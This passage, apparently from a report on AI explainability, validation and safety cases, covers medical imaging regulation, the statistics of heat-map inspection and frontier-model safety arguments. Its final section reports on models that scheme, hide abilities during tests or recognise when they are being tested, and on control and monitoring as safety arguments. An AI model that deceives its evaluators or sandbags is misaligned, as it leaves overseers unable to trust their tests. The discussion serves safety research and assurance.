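| AI Act, Article 13 | The deployer, such as a hospital | With the system and during its use | To interpret the output and use it appropriately | No separate test, but the instructions must be correct |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A person affected by a decision | After the decision | To help the person exercise their rights | No |
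| AI Office powers, 2026 | The AI Office | During supervision or an investigation | To check compliance | No set test, but misleading information can lead to a fine |
| US exemption for decision support | A health professional | With the recommendation | To avoid relying primarily on the software | No |
| FDA draft guidance, 2025 | Users of an AI device | During use | To understand the output | Recommended if the device has explanation tools |
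| EASA concept paper, 2024 | Engineers, authorities and investigators; pilots and controllers | During development and after flights; during operation | To approve or investigate the system; to use it properly | Yes, as guidance |

Only the last two texts ask developers to validate the explanations themselves, and neither is binding.

### Requiring explanations or requiring validation

Some legal scholars think regulators should put less emphasis on explanations. In *Beyond Explainability*, Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (2025) argue for making validation a central part of regulation, meaning ensuring that a system's outputs are reliable, consistent and robust. They point out that explaining a complex model can be expensive or impossible, and that a poor explanation can create an illusion of understanding. A regulator can check outputs without solving either problem.

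They sort systems into four classes, according to whether the outputs are valid and whether people can understand how the system produces them.

| Class | Example or description | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Valid-explainable | A linear model that manages a company's stock | Encourage it, for example through certification |
| Valid-opaque | A deep learning system with reliable outputs | Allow it, with liability rules and incentives for transparency |
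| Pre-valid explainable | A readable system that has had too little testing | Keep it out of high-stakes use and test it under a regulator's supervision |
| Non-valid opaque | A credit-scoring system trained on biased data | Audit it before release and, in some cases, ban it |

IDx-DR, a retinal screening system, is a real example close to the valid-opaque class. It checks photographs of the eye for diabetic damage and indicates whether the clinic should refer the patient to a specialist. The FDA authorised it in 2018 after a study of 900 patients, in which it correctly identified 87.4% of those with more than mild disease and 89.5% of those without. A clinic can use those figures to decide whether to adopt the system, and a heat map would not have changed them.

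Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel's claim that current regulation focuses mainly on explainability is questionable for the AI Act. Article 13 always requires a provider to report tested accuracy, but requires a description of explanation capabilities only if the system has any. They argue more convincingly that checks should continue after release and that independent bodies should carry them out.

Their classes also don't account for false explanations. Suppose the X-ray classifier is accurate and comes with a convincing heat map that doesn't reflect what the classifier uses. A regulator who accepted the map would call the system valid-explainable, when testing the map would have shown it to be valid-opaque. That regulator might then let doctors use the map to decide when to overrule the classifier, although the map is useless for that.

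Validity is just as hard to establish. The hypothetical classifier that detects chest drains would count as valid for treated patients but not for untreated ones, so a regulator has to ask which patients a claim of validity covers.

Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel themselves warn that validation must not become an excuse for keeping systems opaque. They would require developers to invest in explanations that significantly improve fairness, accountability or oversight at a reasonable cost. The practical dispute is therefore mostly about whether validation or explanation should be the unconditional requirement.

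The best argument for requiring both accuracy figures and explanations is that they serve different people. A hospital choosing a triage system needs to know how often it is right. That figure doesn't help a patient whom the system wrongly ranked as low priority. She needs to know, for example, that it recorded her as having no history of asthma, so that she can correct the record. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from a European consumer organisation, argues that explanations under Article 86 must let people effectively challenge decisions. The Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0*, a manual for businesses on the Austrian social ministry's website, likewise states that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court.

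People can sometimes challenge a decision without seeing inside the model. Konrad and colleagues mention notices that explain an adverse decision to the person affected, and counterfactual explanations, which state what would have changed the result. For example, the hospital could tell the patient that the system would have ranked her as urgent if her record had mentioned asthma. Anyone with access to the system can check that statement by adding asthma to her record and running the system again.

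Requiring explanations without testing them could make matters worse. A faithful explanation may be hard to produce and may expose embarrassing flaws. If a plausible one that is easy to produce satisfied the law equally well, developers would have an incentive to supply that instead. The patient might then use her appeal to correct a fact that had no effect on her ranking.

This suggests requiring validated outputs in every high-stakes use, and an explanation where someone needs one to challenge a decision or review an output. Whoever supplies the explanation should also have to show that it is accurate enough for that purpose. Konrad and colleagues include a route of appeal among the six components of Verification Coverage, but they don't make the accuracy of the reasons a separate component.

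### What public device documents disclose

When the FDA allows a medical device onto the market, it usually publishes a summary of the evidence. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan et al., 2024) examined these summaries for 692 devices from 1995 to 2023. Only 46.1% gave detailed results of performance studies, and 1.9% linked to a scientific publication with data on safety and effectiveness. The review also found that 9.0% included a prospective study for surveillance after release, which is the figure Konrad and colleagues cite.

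These percentages cover only what the summaries report. A company may have carried out a study that its summary doesn't mention, but a hospital that has only the summary can't tell. These omissions matter for explanations because a heat map's faithfulness may change when the developer retrains the classifier or the hospital buys a new scanner. If a summary has no plan for checking the diagnoses after release, there is little reason to expect one for the heat maps.

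The review's main figures don't cover explanation features, but the FDA's device categories show how the agency treats marks on an image. One category covers software that moves urgent scans to the front of a radiologist's queue, including products that check for collapsed lungs. By definition, this software does not mark or highlight any location in the original image, so a developer who wanted to add a heat map to guide the radiologist would generally need a different category.

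Software that directs doctors' attention to part of an image belongs to other categories. For one of these, the developer must show that doctors read images better with the software. Most explanation methods in the research literature have never met this demanding requirement. But under this requirement, the mark is a claim about where the disease is. A developer can therefore meet it with a separate network that locates disease, such as the one in Arun and colleagues' comparison, without learning anything about what the original classifier used.

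A summary may contain good evidence that highlighted regions help radiologists but no evidence that the model relied on those regions to reach its diagnosis. A hospital that wants to use the regions as a reason to trust or overrule the diagnosis has to ask the developer for evidence that the highlighting is faithful in this sense.

### Wrong explanations in incident records

Regulators also keep records of harm. *More than algorithms* (Lyell et al., 2023) analysed 266 reports about machine-learning devices, dated from 2015 to October 2021, in MAUDE, the FDA's database of problems with medical devices. Of these reports, 16% described actual harm. Problems with the data going into a device contributed to 82% of the events. Problems with how people used a device occurred in only 7% of the events, but were about four times as likely to cause harm as problems with the device itself.

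Relying on a wrong explanation would probably count as a problem of use, but no public incident entry or investigation report appears to list such reliance as a cause of harm. The nearest cases involve over-reliance on automation that gave its operators no explanation. In one of them, a test car with Uber's automated driving system killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. American investigators established from the car's data that the system had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but had never classified her as a pedestrian. They blamed the operator, who had been looking at her phone, and criticised Uber for doing too little about operators' complacency.

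The lack of recorded cases is weak evidence that wrong explanations are harmless. Suppose each harm caused by a wrong explanation had a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing in a public record with its cause correctly identified. After 500 such harms, the chance that no such record existed would still be about 61% (0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61).

Incident records probably seldom identify a misleading explanation as a cause of harm. If a classifier misses a collapsed lung and the doctor agrees with it partly because of a reassuring heat map, the hospital will probably record a missed diagnosis. To identify the heat map as a cause, an investigator would need a copy of what the doctor saw, the version of the classifier that produced it, and a way to establish what the classifier had used. The hospital may have kept neither the map nor that version. Even if it kept both, researchers have not solved the problem of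 establishing ground truth about what a large network uses.

The investigator would also have to decide whether the doctor would have accepted the diagnosis without the map. In the made-up example from the discussion of human decisions, doctors accepted 8 of 20 wrong outputs without explanations and 13 of 20 with them. If explanations never led a doctor to reject a wrong output they would otherwise have accepted, they caused 5 of the 13 acceptances, or about 38%. An investigator looking at any one of the 13 cases would have to conclude that the doctor would probably have made the same mistake without the explanation. Investigators who name a cause only when it more likely than not made the difference would therefore not name the explanation in any of the 13 cases, including the 5 it caused. Only a comparison between groups, as in a randomised trial, would reveal its effect.

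European records are thin because the duty to report serious incidents with high-risk AI systems does not begin until December 2027 for Annex III systems and August 2028 for Annex I systems, according to Latvijas Banka, the central bank of Latvia. The Commission began consulting on guidance for these reports in September 2025, but the Future of Privacy Forum found that it had not published a final version by summer 2026. For most medical AI, injuries to patients will continue to go through the separate reporting system for medical devices.

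A hospital could keep better records without new science by saving each explanation with the diagnosis, the version of the classifier and the doctor's final decision. Incident forms could also include a question about whether the doctor had seen an explanation. EASA similarly asks developers to record the data needed to explain a system afterwards. Article 13 requires a provider's instructions to describe, where relevant, how deployers can collect and interpret a system's logs, but it doesn't require those logs to include the explanation that the user saw.

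## How validated explanations enter a safety case

The regulatory texts that ask developers to validate explanations are not binding, so for now a developer who wants a hospital to rely on a heat map argues for it voluntarily. Ward and Habli outline such an argument. Its top claim is that a system is sufficiently interpretable in its intended context, and the developer specifies the system, the kind of explanation, who receives it and when. These details depend on what the explanation is for. A doctor deciding whether to accept a diagnosis needs an explanation of that one diagnosis, while an engineer looking for flaws before release needs to know how the classifier behaves across many films.

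### Right method, right context and right format

Ward and Habli divide the top claim into three smaller ones, shown here for the X-ray classifier.

| Claim | What the developer has to support | X-ray example |
|---|---|---|
| Right method | The explanation is of the type the purpose requires, and is faithful enough | The map shows which parts of this film produced this diagnosis |
| Right context | The right people get it at the right time and in the right setting | The doctor sees the map beside the diagnosis, on the screen where she reads films |
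| Right format | Its readers can understand it | The doctor knows that red marks influence on the classifier, not disease |

Faithfulness is part of the claim about method, which is separate from the claim about the type of explanation. A heat map could describe one diagnosis accurately and still be useless to an engineer who wants to know how a new scanner will affect the results.

The right time to give an explanation also varies. Ward and Habli suggest that doctors may need one with every diagnosis, while a self-driving car may need to produce one only after an incident.

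An explanation's format should account for what the reader already believes, as well as being legible. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes a case from 1989, when a fan blade broke in the left engine of a British Midland Boeing 737 and smoke filled the cabin. The pilots knew older 737s, in which the cabin's ventilation depended on the right engine, so they shut the right engine down. The left engine then failed and 47 people died. Several instruments had correctly indicated the left engine, but the pilots held to their first idea. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that an AI co-pilot would have to work out what the pilots wrongly believed and direct their attention to the evidence against it. A doctor could similarly misread a faithful heat map if she has already decided what the red area means.

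### What a segmentation map explains

Ward and Habli apply their pattern to a system that DeepMind published in 2018 for diagnosing retinal disease from eye scans. One neural network labels the tissues in the scan to produce a segmentation map. A second network uses the map to give a diagnosis and a referral, with confidence levels. Retinal specialists work in the same order, so they can follow the system's steps, and they see the map beside each diagnosis.

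Ward and Habli treat faithfulness as settled here because the explanation of the system's logic is the logic itself. They also state that neither network is "interpreted in any way".

The map makes part of the system transparent because the second network receives nothing else, so details of the scan can affect the diagnosis only through the map. If the map shows healthy tissue where the scan shows fluid, a specialist can see the mistake and knows that the diagnosis is based on it. A heat map doesn't provide this guarantee, because the classifier never uses it.

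But the map doesn't show why the first network labelled an area as fluid, or what the second network did with the label. The second network might weigh the amount of fluid, as a specialist would, or it might respond to a ragged edge that one make of scanner leaves in the map. The first possibility is plausible because the system resembles a specialist's procedure, but that resemblance is not evidence of faithfulness. Ward and Habli's argument therefore covers the division into two steps but doesn't explain either step.

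A developer could test the second step quite easily by erasing the fluid from the map, running the second network again and checking whether the diagnosis changes. Such edits are more informative than changes to single pixels because each label on the map means something to a specialist.

### Supporting the claim that a method is faithful

The X-ray heat map needs more support than the retinal system's structure because the heat map is produced by a separate calculation. A developer who claims "this method is faithful here" has to support several smaller claims, each open to doubt. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby recommend writing these doubts into the safety case as defeaters, which are claims that, if true, would undercut another claim or a step in the argument. The developer has to refute each defeater or openly accept it as a remaining risk. Refuted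 defeaters stay on file so that a later reviewer with the same doubt can see the answer.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | A possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The map depends on what the classifier learned | A randomisation test on this classifier, with the hospital's own films | The maps changed only because the method produces noise |
| The map marks a cue when a classifier relies on it, and not otherwise | Known-answer tests on flawed and sound classifiers | The testers knew which cue to look for, and the hospital doesn't |
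| The tests resemble the intended use | A comparison of the networks, films and cues in the tests with the hospital's | The real shortcut is a difference in exposure, which has no position for a map to mark |
| The method misses no more than a stated share of flaws | The number of flawed classifiers tested and the number missed | All the classifiers had the same planted cue |
| The results still apply | New tests after every update | A supplier changed the model without telling anyone |

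The last defeater is realistic for systems built on another company's language model. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that the owner of such a system often can't freeze the version that passed the tests.

The claim about resemblance is the hardest to support. Bloomfield and Rushby separate measured claims, such as "The maps exposed the planted cue in 7 of 10 classifiers," from the useful claims a team wants to make, such as "The maps would expose a shortcut in this classifier." In ordinary software engineering, an established theory often connects the two, such as a theory of what a certain kind of test coverage can reveal. Bloomfield and Rushby say that AI evaluation lacks such theories. No theory predicts from a network's design and data which shortcuts a given heat-map method will miss.

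Safety case assessors also ask how much a piece of evidence adds to existing belief in a claim, and whether it supports the opposite claim equally well. A heat map centred on the lung is weak evidence by this standard, because a classifier that relied on chest drains would produce much the same map.

They consider an argument finished only when its claims are indefeasible, meaning that nobody can conceive of new information that would change the judgement. No current claim that a heat map is faithful comes close, because it is easy to imagine the model using a shortcut that the testers never planted. A developer can still use such a claim, but must record the gap as a remaining risk and keep the rest of the argument from depending too heavily on the claim.

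### Grading methods with the TRUST tiers

If every developer has to assemble this evidence from scratch, hospitals will find the results hard to compare. In *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, Sanchez and Yu (2026) propose a common five-tier scale called TRUST and grade four methods on it.

Iterative random forests (iRF) train many decision trees on biological data and pick out combinations of measurements that keep appearing together. CD-T finds the parts of a language model that matter for a task, in this case grading prostate cancer from pathology reports. SPEX hides words in a language model's input to find combinations that affect the answer. Generative Causal Testing (GCT) turns a model of the brain's response to language into short descriptions, such as "body parts", of what activates a brain region.

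| Tier | Main requirement | iRF | CD-T | SPEX | GCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An accurate model, and a faithful explanation that is relevant to the task | Robust | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| 2 | Review by independent experts, on a realistic scale | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| 3 | Stable results that mean the same to everyone involved | Robust | Partial | Unaddressed | Partial |
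| 4 | Success on many datasets and in settings with known answers | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| 5 | New predictions that later experiments confirm | Robust | Unaddressed | Unaddressed | Robust |

A safety case could use ideas from the scale. In a study of a disease that thickens the heart muscle, biologists reviewed gene interactions without knowing which ones iRF had suggested and which were middling or random. A hospital could likewise ask radiologists to review heat maps mixed with some from a randomised network. If the radiologists approved of the randomised network's maps just as often, their approval of the real ones would not support the safety case.

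The top tier is less suitable for a safety case. GCT has a language model summarise the phrases a brain region should respond to most strongly, then tests the summary by playing specially written stories to people in a scanner. A response from the region supports a claim about the brain, but it doesn't confirm that the original model relied on the summarised concept. Sanchez and Yu themselves warn that the summary can oversimplify or invent things, which breaks the link to the model. Yet GCT gets the highest grade on the highest tier. By the same logic, a heat map could get that grade for helping doctors find a real new sign of disease, even if the classifier had relied on chest drains instead.

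This fits the scale's origins in scientific discovery, where a false account of a model does little harm if it leads to a true discovery. A hospital, by contrast, needs the account itself to be true. For a safety case, the top tier would be better reserved for explanations that predicted failures of the model that later tests confirmed.

Known-answer tests are also oddly placed. Tier 1 requires faithfulness, but these tests enter only at tier 4, as one item among several, and no tier requires a miss rate. The tier 1 evidence that SPEX is faithful is a score 20% higher than that of methods that rate each input separately. This shows that SPEX is more faithful than those methods, but not that it is faithful enough.

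The grades need independent confirmation, since Yu co-wrote the research behind all four methods. Sanchez and Yu gave two of them no credit on the top tier, so they weren't simply promoting their own work. But part of the evidence for iRF's top grade is that 16 of the 20 interactions it found in fruit flies matched already published experiments, which is not a prospective test. The laboratory experiments on heart disease were a better test. They confirmed four of five suggestions, but with so few, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 28% to 99%.

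### How much a clean result is worth

A miss rate is what allows a hospital to work out how far an inspection should reassure it. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the X-ray classifier has a hidden flaw. An inspection with heat maps has a sensitivity of 70%. Its specificity, the share of sound classifiers that get a clean result, is 90%. If the inspection finds nothing, the chance of a flaw becomes

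P(flaw | clean result) = (0.05 × 0.30) / (0.05 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.90) ≈ 1.7%

The numerator is the chance that the classifier has a flaw and the inspection misses it. The denominator adds the chance that the classifier is sound and passes. If the inspection had raised an alarm instead, the chance of a flaw would have risen to about 27%, which is a good reason to investigate but far from proof.

People will disagree about the starting figure of 5%. With these rates, a clean result divides the odds of a flaw by three whatever the starting figure, so a more suspicious hospital that started at 20% would end at about 7.7%.

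The sensitivity is uncertain too. If the 70% comes from finding the flaw in 7 of 10 trials, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 35% to 93%. At the lower end, a clean result reduces the chance of a flaw only to about 3.7%. If the 90% specificity comes from 9 clean results on 10 sound classifiers, its interval starts at about 56%. With both rates at their lowest, a flawed classifier would pass 65% of the time and a sound one 56%, so a pass would slightly raise the chance of a flaw. Both rates are unlikely to be that low at once, but a hospital would want more than 20 trials before it relied on the inspection.

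A method with a perfect record in trials can also still miss flaws. If it misses a share m of all flaws, its chance of finding every flaw in n independent trials is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for m gives the highest miss rate consistent with n perfect trials at 95% confidence.

| Flawed classifiers tested, with none missed | Miss rate that remains possible |
|---|---|
| 10 | About 26% |
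| 30 | About 10% |
| 59 | About 5% |
| 299 | About 1% |

These bounds put the whole 5% chance of error on one side, so they are a little less strict than the interval for 7 finds in 10. One miss in 30 trials would raise the bound from about 10% to about 15%.

The calculation is only an illustration, and it fails if the planted flaws are unlike real ones. Suppose the inspection finds 70% of planted flaws but only 20% of natural ones. A clean result would then lower the chance of a natural flaw from 5% to about 4.5%. More trials with the same planted flaws would make the hospital more confident in the 70% figure, which would still be wrong for natural flaws. A gap like this is quite possible. When Szablewski and colleagues changed how they trained a habit into a language model, one tool found it less than half as often.

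The trials also have to be independent. AuditBench has 56 main models but only 14 behaviours among them, and 16 attempts on one model all test the same flaw. A developer who tested 299 classifiers with the same watermark would have a precise estimate of the miss rate for that watermark but would know little about the miss rate for other cues.

### When two methods share a weakness

A second inspection method does less to make up for a weak first one if both tend to miss the same flaws. If the second had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were independent, two clean results would lower the chance of a flaw from 5% to about 0.6%. But if it missed 80% of the flaws that the first one missed, because both have trouble with the same kind, a second clean result would lower the chance only from 1.7% to about 1.5%, so the second inspection would hardly be worth doing.

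Interpretability methods often share weaknesses. A probe and a sparse autoencoder may read the same layer, in which case neither can detect something the model computes elsewhere. Anthropic's activation oracle for Claude Opus 4.6 was a retrained copy of the model it described, so the two might make the same errors. Two methods may also look independent even though researchers chose both for their success on the same planted flaws.

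Bloomfield and Rushby describe this problem in ordinary engineering, where teams build two versions of a component separately and compare their outputs. They have little doubt that this makes systems more reliable, but say it is very hard to establish by how much. A developer may therefore have good reason to use two methods and still be unable to claim much extra confidence in the safety case.

Measuring how often two methods miss the same flaws requires many flawed models. If the first method misses 30 of 100 flaws, only those 30 can be used to estimate how often the second catches what the first misses.

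### What safety engineers would accept

Bloomfield and Rushby, who were among the first to propose structured safety cases, give interpretability a small role at present. Their argument starts from the failure rates that critical systems must achieve. In commercial aircraft, a catastrophic failure should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. If engineers test a system for some number of hours without a failure and know nothing else about it, it has only about a 50% chance of running that long again without failing. To support the aircraft figure by testing alone, engineers would need about a billion hours, or roughly 115,000 years.

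Engineers supplement testing by examining how the system works and how its makers built it, until they are, say, 95% confident that it contains no faults. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, failure-free testing then supports a prediction of failure-free operation for about ten times as long as the test. Confidence in the first year of service might require a prediction of 100,000 hours without a failure, which would take 10,000 hours of testing. Experience from that year then supports the prediction for the next.

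Interpretability could in principle do for neural networks what this examination does for aircraft software. If a team understood a network well enough to be 95% confident that it had no dangerous faults, a feasible amount of testing could provide the remaining assurance. Bloomfield and Rushby consider such understanding infeasible for machine learning today. The illustrative inspection doesn't provide it either. A clean result leaves the hospital about 98% sure that there is no flaw, but most of that confidence comes from the assumed starting figure of 95%, and it concerns only one kind of flaw.

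They prefer to trust the AI component as little as possible and to surround it with simpler parts, called guards, that engineers can verify. For the X-ray classifier, a guard might send every film from an unfamiliar scanner straight to a radiologist. The guard works the same way whether or not anyone can explain the classifier. Guards have limits, because a guard that has to recognise something in an image may itself need machine learning.

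Explanations have a place in this design if something independent can check them. Suppose a loan approval system reports that it would have approved an application if the applicant's income had been $5,000 higher. A conventional program can compare that statement with the bank's policy and reject the decision if they conflict. Bloomfield and Rushby say that in some applications it then doesn't matter how the system produced the decision or the explanation. They also caution that developers can manipulate such explanations. The approach also needs a written policy, and none exists for what a collapsed lung looks like.

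Where failures do limited harm, they accept that well-designed statistical testing might be enough instead of aircraft standards, provided the tests sample real use properly. A classifier used as a second reader might qualify, and its developer could then leave the heat map out of the safety case.

Their view of different kinds of argument also favours inherently interpretable models. They compare two arguments that a power reactor won't explode like a bomb. One is that its core doesn't contain enough of the right material. The other is that it does, but an explosion is very unlikely. The first is much stronger because it covers every circumstance. Similarly, if a readable model has no input for the hospital's name, its developer can show that it never uses the name directly, although other inputs may still reveal the hospital. If a large network takes whole films as input, the developer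 can only estimate how likely a shortcut is.

### Proposals for frontier models

Developers of the most capable language models have borrowed the safety case for the harder task of arguing that a model won't cause a catastrophe. *Safety Cases* (2024), by Clymer and colleagues, describes four kinds of argument for this. The first two columns of the table below follow their scheme, and the last shows what interpretability could contribute to each kind.

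| Argument | What the developer claims | What interpretability could add |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The AI can't cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting | Evidence that the model didn't hide abilities during tests |
| Control | The AI can't cause one given the safeguards around it | An alarm with known rates of misses and false alarms |
| Trustworthiness | The AI behaves well even though it could do great harm | An account of its aims complete enough to rule out harmful ones |
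| Deference | Credible AI advisers say that the AI is safe | Reasons to believe the advisers |

What interpretability must establish differs greatly between these arguments. A control argument can use a probe only as a detector, while a trustworthiness argument needs an explanation that is true and nearly complete. A deference argument raises the same question about the advisers. Clymer and colleagues include interpretability among their examples of control arguments, under the heading of constrained reasoning.

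Anthropic's *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* (2024) outlines hypothetical arguments for models that need a higher level of safeguards. One relies on mechanistic interpretability, one on control measures and one on the incentives that training gives a model. Only the first relies mainly on interpretability, so it is the only one that would fail entirely if the interpretability tools missed too much.

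OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research have made a different kind of case, based on behaviour. They trained a model to recall safety rules and reason about them before it answered, and reported that scheming fell from over 10% to under 1%. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, read this as an implicit argument that the developer has reduced a risk and may accept what remains. One defeater is that the model may have learned to recognise the tests. Interpretability could help to answer this, but it would support the behavioural evidence rather than replace it.

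Feakins and his co-authors come from safety engineering, and one of them, Habli, also co-wrote the pattern for interpretability. They argue that most safety cases for frontier models begin too late, because they usually rest on tests that found nothing wrong with the finished model. Aircraft engines, they say, are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout their design, not merely because test flights didn't end in a crash. Ward and Habli's pattern already allows for this by planning several versions of the safety case, starting when the team collects its data. Interpretability has a different use at each stage. Early on, it might reveal that nearly all the X-rays of collapsed lungs show a chest drain, while the developer can still collect better ones. After release, it would mainly help explain individual decisions.

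Feakins and colleagues also find gaps in the arguments themselves. One template from the UK AI Security Institute places evidence directly under the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, with no argument connecting the two. The step from a measured claim to a useful one lacks the same kind of argument.

Their own example still has some of this problem. It outlines a safety case against two dangers: help with weapons of mass destruction, and a model that only pretends to share its developer's aims. One piece of evidence for the second part is that interpretability techniques found signs of awareness of being tested in fewer than "X%" of examples. Leaving the number blank is reasonable in an outline, but a developer who filled it in would also need the tool's miss rate. If the tool flagged 3% of examples and detected only 30% of real cases, with no false alarms, the true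 figure would be 10%. A low number would also be hard to reach at present. Anthropic's internal evidence linked such awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2.

Some people in the field doubt that safety cases help at all. Feakins and colleagues cite Greenblatt, who thinks safety cases make developers reason worse and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Safety engineers have a similar worry about "paper safety", where a document is written only to confirm a decision already made. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case gathers evidence about risks throughout development. That answer depends on who writes the defeaters, the doubts that could undermine the case, because a developer who wants to release a model has little reason to look for doubts that would stop it. An outside reviewer should therefore be able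 to add some.

Lee and colleagues place mechanistic evidence among seven families of evidence for AI safety cases, alongside test results, expert judgement, formal methods and data from real use. A moderately reliable method can be useful in an argument that combines several of these, provided it doesn't make the same mistakes as the others. An argument that rests on interpretability alone needs a far more reliable method. Nanda described a highly reliable safeguard as one with something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. To show with 95% confidence that a tool misses no more than one dangerous model in 1,000, a developer would have to test it on 2,995 flawed models without a miss, and the flaws would have to resemble the ones the developer is worried about.
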